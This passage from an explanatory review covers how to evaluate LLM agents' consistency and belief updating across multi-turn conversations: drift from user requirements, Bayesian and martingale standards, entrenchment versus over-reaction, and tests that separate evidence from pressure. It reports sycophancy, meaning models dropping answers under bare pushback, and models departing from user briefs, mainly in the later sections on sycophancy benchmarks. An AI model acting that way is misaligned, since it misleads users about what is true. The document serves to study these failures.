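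Claude Opus 4.6 scored how well the final proposals met the requirements, from 0 to 4. Proposals written in one go averaged 3.77, and the average after six turns of "Continue" was 3.66. But in the "Continue" condition, GPT-5.4 replaced Opus as the judge of Claude Sonnet's proposals, and it scored Sonnet about 0.81 points lower than Opus did. Sonnet wrote about a seventh of the proposals, so the change of judge could have lowered the average by about 0.12, enough to explain the whole drop.

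Proposals got worse when the user kept asking for improvements, such as more novelty or one more component. GPT-5.4 restated the brief correctly but still departed from it in 7.9% of runs, the lowest share of any model, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 93.4%, the highest. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the shares ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus classed about nine in ten of these departures as stretching a requirement without clearly breaking it. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals they checked from runs with repeated requests, compared with 7.7% of those written in one go.

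Nobody asked these models to drop a requirement, but the new requests competed with the old ones. In a thread, a request for a punchier letter could similarly compete with A's concession. However, both benchmarks concern rules that a user imposed, and an agent might treat its own claims differently.

### A correct history and the agent's own history

Before running a long test, the evaluator has to decide whether to write agent A's earlier messages or let A produce the whole conversation itself. If the evaluator writes them, A's history can include a clear and correct concession, and every model starts from the same place. If A continues from its own earlier answers (a self-conditioned history), the test is closer to how agents work, but a late failure may come from a mistake made much earlier.

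*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, April 2026) uses a benchmark called ChronoScope, which asks chains of questions about facts that change over time. One chain asks who ran Apple in 1998 and then what products that person oversaw, without repeating the year. The model receives the correct earlier answers, its own earlier answers, or only the current question.

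GPT-4, the best of the nine models, answered 51.6% of final questions correctly with a correct history, 35.3% with its own history and 16.4% with no history. As chains grew from two questions to five, its accuracy stayed at about 53% with a correct history but fell to 12% with its own, widening the gap from about 17 points to 41. With its own history, GPT-4 answered every question correctly in only 1.5% of chains.

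Atri and colleagues read this as a failure to keep track of the period under discussion, but a correct history also supplies facts the model may not have known. A model that names the wrong head of Apple in 1998 will list the wrong products even if it remembers the year. Most of the models are also old or small, and the best of them got almost half the final questions wrong even when given every earlier answer.

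Removing a model's earlier answers helps much less than replacing them with correct ones. Li, Li and colleagues tested removal with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026). They replaced each of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

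Particular replies can still make the result worse. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements could have happened by chance. But in a check on one model, Qwen3-14B, editing the history helped more than running the same history again.

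A model's earlier replies can also help it, depending on the task. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on conversation histories that contained the model's own replies, GPT-5.5's replies, or only the user's messages.

| What the final reply had to do | Own history | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a fact mentioned casually long before | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
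| Use the latest of several revised values | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold off until a condition was met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

When a user mentions cat hair on the couch and asks for flower recommendations 40 turns later, the model benefits from a good earlier reply that turned the remark into an explicit warning about plants toxic to cats. When a user keeps changing a price, the model's own summaries leave old prices in the context window, where they interfere with the new one. Scores run from 0 to 100. Each condition had only one run and one judge, but the differences on revised values are large.

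A's concession revises its earlier claim. If A blamed the roadworks in six messages before dropping that explanation in one, its context window contains six statements of the old view and one of the new. An evaluator can remove this repetition by supplying a short, tidy history, so both versions are worth running. An agent that passes with the tidy history and fails with its own can use a clear concession, but may not cope with the repetition in its own earlier messages.

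### How much current models lose over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) is the best-known measurement of the loss. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns, and performance fell by 39% on average. Models often answered before they had all the information and then relied on that answer. Facts also reach a discussion gradually, as when A blamed the roadworks before B supplied the dates. Later studies such as *Found in Conversation* (2026) also give the model all the pieces in a single message, to check that the loss comes from spreading them over several turns and not from their wording.

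Newer models still perform somewhat worse when instructions arrive in pieces. In the 2,989 comparisons by Li and colleagues, 977 results, or about a third, were clearly worse than with the full instruction. That count leaves out the results that improved, which reduce the average loss. The loss also varied with the model and the task, and models that did better with full instructions did not reliably lose less when the instructions were split.

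Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, asked how much an ordinary earlier conversation worsens a model's reply to a final request that makes sense without it. A judge compared each model's reply at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns with its reply to the final request alone. If the conversation made no difference, the judge would prefer each reply half the time. It preferred the reply in the conversation 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B. These percentages measure the judge's preferences, so they don't show whether a model got more answers wrong.

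Hy-MultiTurn is much harder. Its 209 Chinese conversations have up to 76 turns, and the last reply depends on what came before. Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations between May and July 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 77.2% with partial credit, but only 41.1% of its replies met every requirement. They picked the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the 59% failure rate doesn't predict how often an agent would fail in an ordinary thread. The benchmark also has no single-message versions of its tasks, so it doesn't measure how much spreading a task over several turns lowers the scores.

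One of its cases shows that a recent model can recall information without using it properly. In the conversation about flowers, Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and the fact that lilies are toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats.

How much a long conversation reduces accuracy depends on the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94.0% of its correct answers when the conversation grew very long, while the open models lost far more.

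### Restating the commitment

The remedy that takes the least compute is to repeat the commitment to the model. Zhu and Yuan tested a system that adds a block of active rules to every turn, rewrites each rule as a condition that software can check, and has the model try again up to twice if a reply fails. With this system, Gemini-3.1-Pro's retention at turn 12 rose from 54.0% to 78.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8.0 points, GPT-5.4 gained 3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus gained 2.4. The added block alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used about 13% more tokens.

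Reminders also help when there is no long conversation to remember. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models a formatting rule and a demanding task in one prompt. Adding the task reduced compliance with the rule by 2% to 21%, and a more prominent reminder restored it to between 90% and 100%. Reminders may therefore work by making one demand stand out among several rather than by helping the model remember.

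Having the model itself restate the commitment is less reliable. Kruthof had models pause to review the brief after turns 2 and 4, and their average score for meeting its requirements was 3.46, compared with 3.45 without the reviews. The harsher judge scored Sonnet's reviewed proposals, which may hide a small improvement. The reviews helped some models and not others.

An outdated written record can also do harm. Zhu and Yuan ran 35 dialogues in which the user cancelled or changed the rule. Given only the dialogue, models wrongly followed the old rule once. When the researchers added a block that still listed the old rule, models followed it 26 times (74.3%). With a corrected block, they never did. If A's notes still contain "roadworks to blame" and A reads them before every reply, it may keep returning to an explanation it has given up in public.

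### Training for recall and for consistency

Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to copy the relevant earlier messages into its reasoning trace before answering. The model learned first from a larger model's examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for quoting the right messages and for giving answers close to the reference. On the team's own set of long dialogues, its F1 score was 78.4, against 75.0 for the best alternative. On two public question sets, it gained 0.9 and 2.5 points.

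As the forked tests would suggest, a model trained to recall earlier messages can still answer wrongly after quoting the right one. In eight-turn dialogues, the model had recalled what it needed in 56.1% of the remaining errors. That share fell to 38.8% at 32 turns, where the model more often missed the relevant message or picked the wrong one.

Training on more conversations also helps. Graf and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Fine-tuning on example replies raised the rate at which the judge preferred the model's replies in conversation from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered its scores on separate tests of instruction following and general knowledge by about five points each. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised the preference rate less, from 35.0% to 41.2%, but left those scores almost unchanged.

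In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from breaking character when they simulate people. A model playing a depressed patient, for instance, might become cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist. The team had a judge model check each line against the character's description and used its verdicts as the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B. Consistency with the description rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. These must be relative gains, at least for casual conversation, because the untrained model had already scored 0.62 out of 1 there.

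The reward and the main test used the same kind of verdict, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge, although human ratings of ten dialogues also showed improvement. The bigger problem for discussions, which Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the reward may penalize justified changes of position. If A's description said that A blames the roadworks, this training would reward A for still blaming them after B had supplied the dates.

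### Whether an agent made consistent in this way is reasoning

An agent that relies on a written record can still count as reasoning. People keep minutes of meetings, and an agent that notes its concession, reads the note before drafting the letter and leaves out the roadworks has used the concession. But the agent has to keep the note correct. In the test with changed rules, the researchers wrote the blocks, so the near-perfect results with a corrected block show mainly that models follow prominent notes. An agent that writes its own notes can get them wrong, as the models with promise ledgers did in Wei and colleagues' study.

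The 35 dialogues without any block are better evidence of reasoning, though still modest. In 33 of them, the models changed their behaviour when the rule changed, and they could have learned of the change only from the conversation. But the user had announced each change outright, whereas B gave only two dates and A had to work out what they meant for its explanation.

Training raises the same issue, because an agent that has learned never to drop a commitment will pass every forked test in which the commitment still holds. The test also needs histories in which somebody has given the agent a good reason to withdraw its commitment. Suppose training increases A's success on unchanged commitments from 70% to 95% but lowers its success on withdrawn ones from 80% to 40%. A benchmark with only unchanged commitments would show a gain of 25 points. With equal numbers of both, A's average would fall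 from 75% to 67.5%.

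## Measuring how far a position moves and how far it should

In the examples so far, A has either kept its roadworks explanation or dropped it. Often the right response is to keep an explanation but be less sure of it. After B's message about the dates, for example, A could reasonably still think that the roadworks may be to blame, but with less confidence. To judge that response, an evaluator needs to know how sure A was before and after B's message, and how much the message should have changed this.

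Researchers can find the first two by asking A the same question before and after the conversation. They could ask A to choose between two statements, such as "the roadworks caused Thursday's delay" and "something else did". This is easy to score but crude, because A's choice flips if its confidence in the first statement falls from 51% to 49%, but not if it falls from 95% to 55%.

A scale from 0 to 100 measures both movements, but its meaning depends on the question. An answer of 70 is a probability if the question is "How likely is it that the roadworks caused the delay?", but a degree of support if the question is "How far do you agree that the council should stop the roadworks?"

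The evaluator can also give A a task in which each option implies a position, such as deciding whether to complain to the council or to the bus company. This comes closest to what agents do in practice. However, an action can have several motives, and A might write to the council only because the council's complaints form is shorter.

### Asking twice with nothing in between

Models usually draw their words at random, so A may answer differently the second time even if nothing has happened in between. Suppose A chooses the roadworks with probability 0.8 whenever anyone asks, and each answer is independent. If an evaluator asks before and after a debate that has no effect, A will still appear to change its mind in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of runs. With a probability of 0.95, the figure is 9.5%. To get a baseline, the evaluator needs to ask the question twice with no conversation in between and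 measure how often the answers differ.

Scales have a similar problem if the evaluator counts movement against the first answer as positive. Suppose A's answers vary randomly around 50. Whether the first answer is 60 or 40, the second will be 50 on average. In either case, the evaluator counts an average of 10 points of movement against the first answer, although nothing has influenced A.

A model's answer to a question can also change its later answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently.

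An evaluator can avoid this effect by asking each question in a separate copy of the thread, as in the forked tests. If both questions have to appear in one conversation, they should in the baseline too. A further control with unrelated text of the same length would show whether length alone shifts the answers.

### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used all three measures before and after four activities. In the debates, two models took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request, and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer with a single technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the views of respected people.

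The other two activities were not meant to change the model's position. In the reading condition, the model summarized a political text of up to 80,000 words. Half of the 14 texts leaned conservative and half progressive. The model answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. In the research condition, it searched the web for material on the same texts and wrote a report.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's position changed. The first number in each cell is for the forced choice and the second is for the action. The persuasion column covers persuasion with facts.

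| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
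| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed its choice in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and Grok 4 changed its choice in 27.2% after reading texts. The figure for Grok is the average over all 14 texts, with 34.2% for the conservative ones and 20.2% for the progressive ones, although the paper's abstract says that Grok had read texts "from the opposing position". The conservative philosophy was only in Grok's context window and the model itself did not change, although *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng on AIhub, describes Grok as having been "trained on" it.

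Geng and colleagues didn't measure how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again without reading anything in between. They compared each model's answers after reading with its first answers, then tested whether the average share of changed answers was above zero. A share can't be negative, so a model that answered at random would also pass this test. The low p-values therefore don't establish AIhub's claim that the shifts were "not noise".

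Other results in the study do suggest that many of the shifts were real. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its survey answers after research, so chance can explain little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Grok's increase, from 10.8% after research to 27.2% after reading, is also large, though chance could account for more of its changes. The effect also depended heavily on the text. Grok's choices changed on 51.0% of questions after *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and on 13.7% after *The Second Sex*.

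On the 0 to 100 scale, the first of these texts moved Grok by an average of 56.3 points and the second by 1.2. None of the progressive texts moved it by more than 1.2 points, even though 14% to 28% of its choices changed. Many of the changed choices may have been on questions where Grok was nearly indifferent. Geng and colleagues also point out that the models leaned progressive to begin with, which left them more room to move the other way.

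Chance may matter more in the debates, because the questions were chosen for the two models' opposite answers, and this favours questions on which a model's answer is unstable.

The models' stated choices and their actions often changed at different rates. After debates, Claude changed its choice in 24.9% of cases and its action in 40.0%, while GPT-5 changed its action less often than its choice. Under persuasion, both models' choices changed mostly in the early rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. These overall rates don't show whether the choice and the action changed on the same questions, so an evaluator can't tell from them whether an agent acts against its stated position.

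The actions are also a noisy measure. In one task, a model working at a border checkpoint refused entry to an applicant without documents, and the judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But an officer who favours looser controls might also follow the rules. In most models, actions changed almost as often after research as after reading, although choices changed much less. This would make sense if much of the change in actions came from random variation. (Grok's figures are uncertain here, because its results for individual texts average 32.5% after reading and not the 23.3% in the summary table.)

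These percentages are not error rates, because a debate opponent may have had the better argument and a book may contain good reasons to change one's mind. Geng and colleagues did not rate the arguments, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's 54.7% was warranted updating and how much was capitulation.

The researchers tested whether the shifts after reading depended on the relevant passages. For ten survey topics, they found the 200 sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to the topic and replaced them with a placeholder. Grok still changed its position in 90% of cases after conservative texts, about as often as with the full text. This suggests that a book's general leaning was enough to move it. That is worrying, because a book's leaning is poor evidence about, say, rent control. But the 200 sentences alone also produced a shift in 90% of cases, so the relevant passages were enough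 as well.

### Measures that mix different kinds of change

Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, tested models in 1,180 conversations of 15 questions each, on contentious subjects such as vaccines and nutrition. Some questions supported a claim and others challenged it. Before each answer, the model searched the web and received 20 pages. GPT-4o then labelled the answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear. The label could change up to 14 times per conversation, and it changed an average of 9.2 times for GPT-4o-mini, 5.4 for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

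Some of these changes may reflect the changing questions rather than a change of position. A model that considers coffee good for the heart overall can still list coffee's risks when asked about them, and the judge may label that answer critical. Each search also brought in new pages, which may have contained new evidence. To separate these effects, the evaluator could ask the same question in a separate copy of the conversation after each answer, and give the model an identical set of pages every time.

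Ratnakar and Raghavendra's main measure, the Chameleon Score, is even harder to interpret. It combines how often a model changes its stance with its apparent confidence and its tendency to reuse sources, so a model that never changes its position can get a high score by citing the same good source throughout. The published scores also don't match the formula. GPT-4o-mini's stance changes and reused sources should give it about 0.60 even with zero confidence, but the paper reports 0.51.

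*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested whether seven models from 2024 could keep up with a user's changing views, not whether the models' own positions changed. One of its measures, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, would also work for an agent's own position. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. If A moved in 80% of threads where B supplied dates and in 30% of threads where C only expressed doubt, its index would be 0.5. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42. The index ignores the direction and size of the movement, so A's score would also rise if it became more confident after B's objection.

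Myakala and colleagues also report that models which followed real changes of view well were worse at resisting unsupported drift. Their drift score is weak evidence for this because it compares the direction of the model's update with the direction the user's view really moved, in sessions where that view was supposed to stay the same. If the user's view did not move at all, the model gets a perfect score however far its estimate moved. *Belief Revision* (2024) provides better evidence of a trade-off. Among about 30 models, those that were good at revising a conclusion often did worse when no revision was needed.

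### How far B's message should move A

The odds calculation that weighed two explanations of A's reply is Bayes' rule, and it also sets a standard for how far A itself should move:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose agent A is 70% sure that the roadworks caused Thursday's delay. The odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If B's message is four times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the new odds are 2.33 × 1/4 ≈ 0.58, and the new probability is 0.58/1.58, or about 37%. If A stays at 70%, it has ignored the message, and if it drops to 5%, it has overreacted. A forced choice between true and false would not distinguish the drop to 5% from the correct update, because A would switch from true to false in both cases.

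Now another participant repeats B's dates and names B as the source. A already has this evidence, so it should stay at 37%. If it applied the same factor again, it would fall to about 13%. A report from someone who had checked the street independently would be new evidence and could justify a further fall.

The calculation is only as accurate as the figure of four, which an ordinary thread doesn't provide. In an experiment, the evaluator can set it, for example by telling A that B's reports are right 80% of the time whatever the truth is. B's report that the roadworks were not to blame then has a probability of 0.8 if they weren't and 0.2 if they were, a ratio of four. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask A in separate copies of the thread how likely B's message would be in each case, then check whether A's update fits those estimates.

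The second method tests A's consistency with itself separately from its knowledge of buses. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that this separation matters because most consistency tests use questions with known answers, and so mix up a model's consistency with its ability to solve the task.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) correlates models' updates with ideal Bayesian ones and finds that the match gets worse over extended interactions. The correlation shows whether larger updates occur where they should, but not whether updates are too large or too small overall, so an agent that always moved twice as far as it should would have a perfect correlation.

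### Whether a reasoner can predict its own updates

A second Bayesian standard doesn't require the evaluator to know the strength of the evidence. Just before B reports from the street, A is 70% sure of the roadworks explanation and knows that B is right 80% of the time. The probability that B will report against the explanation is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and A's confidence would then fall to 37%. With probability 0.62, B will report in favour of it, and A's confidence would rise to 90%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 0.38 × 0.368 + 0.62 × 0.903 = 0.70, which is A's starting confidence.

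This equality between a reasoner's present probability and its expected future probability is called the martingale property. If A expected to end up at 60% on average, it should move to 60% now. A can tell that a rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger, so the two balance out. The common statement that a reasoner can't predict the direction of its own updates is therefore slightly imprecise.

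He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They record an agent's probability before and after it reasons about each of many questions, and fit a straight line that predicts the update from the starting probability. The Martingale Score M is the slope of that line:

M = Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

Here pᵢ is the starting probability on question i, Δᵢ is the update, and a bar marks an average. If the expected update is zero at every starting probability, updates and starting probabilities have no covariance, so the true slope is zero.

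The table shows invented results for three agents that start with the same probabilities on four claims about buses.

| Claim | Start | Agent 1 ends at | Agent 2 ends at | Agent 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new depot will open on time | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Too few drivers turned up on Monday | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Fares will rise this year | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
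| The roadworks caused Thursday's delay | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| **Slope** | | **+0.35** | **0** | **−0.35** |

The average starting probability is 0.5, so the four starting probabilities differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.20. Agent 1's updates are −0.10, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, with an average of zero. Multiplying each update by the matching difference and adding the results gives 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07, and 0.07/0.20 = 0.35. Agent 1 became surer of whatever it already thought likely, a pattern that He and colleagues call entrenchment. Agent 3 moved back towards the middle each time.

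A negative slope like Agent 3's can be a sign of over-reaction across several rounds. If A's probability drops to 13% after B's message when it should have dropped to 37%, later evidence will on average pull it back up. Low probabilities will then tend to be followed by rises and high ones by falls.

A slope of zero isn't proof of good reasoning. An agent that never changes its position has updates of zero and therefore a slope of zero, even if it ignores all the evidence. Agent 2 also has a slope of zero, yet it rose at both extremes and fell in the middle. If it did this on hundreds of questions, its updates would be easy to predict, but a straight line would miss the pattern. (With only four questions, none of these slopes would mean much.)

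### Entrenchment while reasoning, over-reaction to data

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, statements from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models wrote out their reasoning step by step, and GPT-4o assigned a probability after each step. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. Telling models to think critically barely changed the average slope.

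The slope averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. At 0.103, the gap between two claims that start 50 points apart grows by about 5 points in one step, which can add up over a long reasoning trace. When two copies of a model debated forecasts instead, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

One weakness is that the judge was told to give its own probability as an independent observer, so the results may partly show how a reader responds to one-sided reasoning. However, GPT-4o's ratings did correlate well with those of two human evaluators. The study also covers only a model reasoning by itself, and He and colleagues leave responses to new outside evidence for later work.

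*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied such responses in newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each round, a model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of ingredients for a chemical reaction, and saw the results before choosing the next batch. A second model read the first model's reasoning trace and estimated the probability it assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred these probabilities from the experiments the first model chose.

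The slopes were negative for every model, and both ways of estimating the probabilities gave similar findings. The first results moved the models' probabilities about three times as much as later ones did. A second measure compares movement with uncertainty. For an ideal reasoner, the expected squared movement of its probabilities equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. (In the example of B's report, both are about 0.135 if we measure uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.) The models' probabilities moved more than their uncertainty fell, which is consistent with the negative slopes.

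Errors in measuring probabilities can make a perfectly rational agent look as if it overreacts. Suppose A is at 70% and falls to 37%, but the judge records the starting point as 80%. The recorded update is then −43 points instead of −33. If the judge records 60%, it is −23. High recorded starting points therefore go with larger recorded falls. For a rational agent, the measured slope tends towards

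−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true probabilities + variance of the errors).

If the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2.

Akke and colleagues corrected for this by using the probability recorded one round earlier, whose error should be unrelated to the errors in the current update. In a simulation with an ideal reasoner, the correction changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002. The models' slopes remained negative after the correction. Independent errors can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found without this correction, because such errors would have pushed the slopes down. Errors that carry over from one step to the next could have a different effect, and they are possible here because the judge filled in all the steps of a reasoning trace together.

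The two findings are compatible because the tasks were so different. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model that started with an opinion could find more reasons for it, and no new facts arrived that might contradict it. In the biochemical tasks, new results arrived in every round and filled more and more of the context window. Akke and colleagues think the models stick closely to whatever data are in their context. One agent could therefore show both tendencies in a thread, becoming more convinced of the roadworks explanation while it drafts a post and then abandoning it too readily when B replies. Neither study tested this, and they used different models, so part of the difference may also come from the models.

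### When the starting probabilities are wrong

An agent that uses the evidence perfectly can still show a nonzero slope. The martingale property describes what the agent should expect given its own probabilities, while an evaluator measures what happens on average in the world. The two match only if the agent's starting probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that claims it rates at 70% are true 70% of the time.

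An overconfident agent can appear to over-react to evidence when its mistake was in its starting probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the claims it rates at 90% are true, as are 30% of those it rates at 10%. It then sees conclusive evidence on every claim and correctly moves to 100% or 0%. The claims that started at 90% end at 70% on average, a fall of 20 points, and those that started at 10% rise by 20. The slope is −0.4/0.8 = −0.5, which looks like over-reaction even though the agent handled the evidence correctly.

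An underconfident agent produces the opposite result. Suppose 80% of the claims it rates at 60% are true, and 20% of the claims it rates at 40% are true. Conclusive evidence then raises the first group's average rating by 20 points and lowers the second's by 20. The slope is +2, which looks like extreme entrenchment.

This could account for some of He and colleagues' positive slopes, because a model that starts with a cautious guess and reasons its way to a justified, firmer view would have a positive slope. For forecasts, their accuracy results count against this explanation. Steeper slopes went with worse forecasts, but they should have gone with better ones if the models were only correcting excessive caution. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. In the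 step-by-step setups, a slope near zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to one above it. The conference papers showed no such link, and ChangeMyView has no correct answers to check against.

Overconfident starting points could likewise account for some of the negative slopes in the biochemical tasks, especially as the first results caused the largest movements. Akke and colleagues' simulation doesn't rule this out, because its ideal reasoner started with probabilities that matched how the simulation chose the right answer. But mistaken ideas about chemistry can't be the whole explanation, because the slopes were also negative when the researchers replaced the ingredients with arbitrary words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini".

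An evaluator who writes the threads can avoid the problem by controlling the truth. For instance, the evaluator could make the roadworks the real cause in 70% of the threads, tell A that percentage at the start, and have B report correctly 80% of the time. Other sets of threads would use different starting percentages, because estimating a slope requires more than one. If A adopts the stated percentages, its starting probabilities are calibrated by design, and the evaluator knows exactly what probability A should end with in each thread.

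## Telling a response to evidence from a response to pressure

Most tests of pushback are simpler than threads with known probabilities. One user tells the agent that it is wrong, and the evaluator counts how often the agent changes its answer. Evaluators use this count to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the facts. In an argument, a sycophantic agent gives in. But the count also includes answers the agent changed because it learned something.

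An evaluator can test whether A is responding to evidence or to pressure by varying what the user says after A has attributed Thursday's delay to the roadworks. The user might offer good evidence, such as a council notice that the works ended on Tuesday, or bad evidence, such as a notice about a different street. The user might also disagree without giving a reason ("I don't think that's right"). As a baseline, the user can repeat the question without disputing the answer.

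Each version should follow both correct and incorrect first answers, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by always keeping its answer or always changing it.

Good evidence can also mislead. Suppose the council's notice was genuine but the works overran until Friday. In that case A's first answer was correct, but A could not have known the notice was out of date, so it was still justified in dropping the roadworks. The evaluator should therefore expect good evidence to change both correct and incorrect answers.

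The table shows invented results for two agents. Each cell gives the number of threads, out of 100, in which the agent changed its answer.

| Agent and first answer | Good evidence | Bad evidence | Bare disagreement | No challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, correct | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent 1, incorrect | 90 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Agent 2, correct | 35 | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| Agent 2, incorrect | 35 | 35 | 35 | 15 |

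Each agent changed 240 of its 800 answers, or 30%. Agent 1 changed its answer 72.5 percentage points more often after good evidence than after bad, averaged over its two rows. For Agent 2 the difference was zero, so it reacts to being challenged regardless of what the challenge contains.

Bare disagreement raised Agent 1's rate of change by 15 points when its first answer was incorrect and not at all when it was correct. That pattern needn't be capitulation. An objection can prompt an agent to check its work, and a competent check overturns mostly wrong answers. Agent 2 gave up correct and incorrect answers equally often. (Disagreement from somebody who might know is also weak evidence by the Bayesian standard, so the thread should make clear what the user is in a position to know.)

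### Why one rate of changed answers misleads

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran the no-challenge control on a large scale. They replayed short conversations about 760,000 times with eleven commercial models. Each replay contained a question, an earlier answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matched control deleted the pushback, so the effect of the pushback is the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it. The subtraction is needed because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on the longer arithmetic problems even when nobody had objected.

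The wording of the pushback determined which models looked sycophantic. In most questions, the model judged whether the narrator's action in a short moral story was wrong or acceptable. The user pushed back either by asserting the opposite verdict or by challenging the answer without offering another. How much a model gave way to one kind of pushback did not predict how much it gave way to the other (average rank correlation −0.01), though the models ranked similarly across different wordings of the same kind (0.82 and 0.88). GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed its answer.

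The answer format can also distort the results. When Huang and Zhang asked yes-or-no questions, pressure often made the models more inclined to answer "no", whatever the question was. "No" clears the narrator if the question is "Was the action wrong?" but condemns the narrator if it is "Was the action acceptable?" A benchmark that uses only one phrasing will count part of the drift towards "no" as a change of verdict, or miss real changes that the drift hides. Averaging over both phrasings removes much, but not all, of the problem.

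How much a model moves overall also depends on how many hard questions the benchmark contains. Before applying any pressure, the researchers asked each model each moral question 21 times. A confidently stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers had split fairly evenly than on questions where all 21 answers agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten most uncertain questions and by 25.5 on average. Models could still be swayed on questions they had answered unanimously, and these were numerous enough to account for about half of the total movement in the three models that opinions swayed most.

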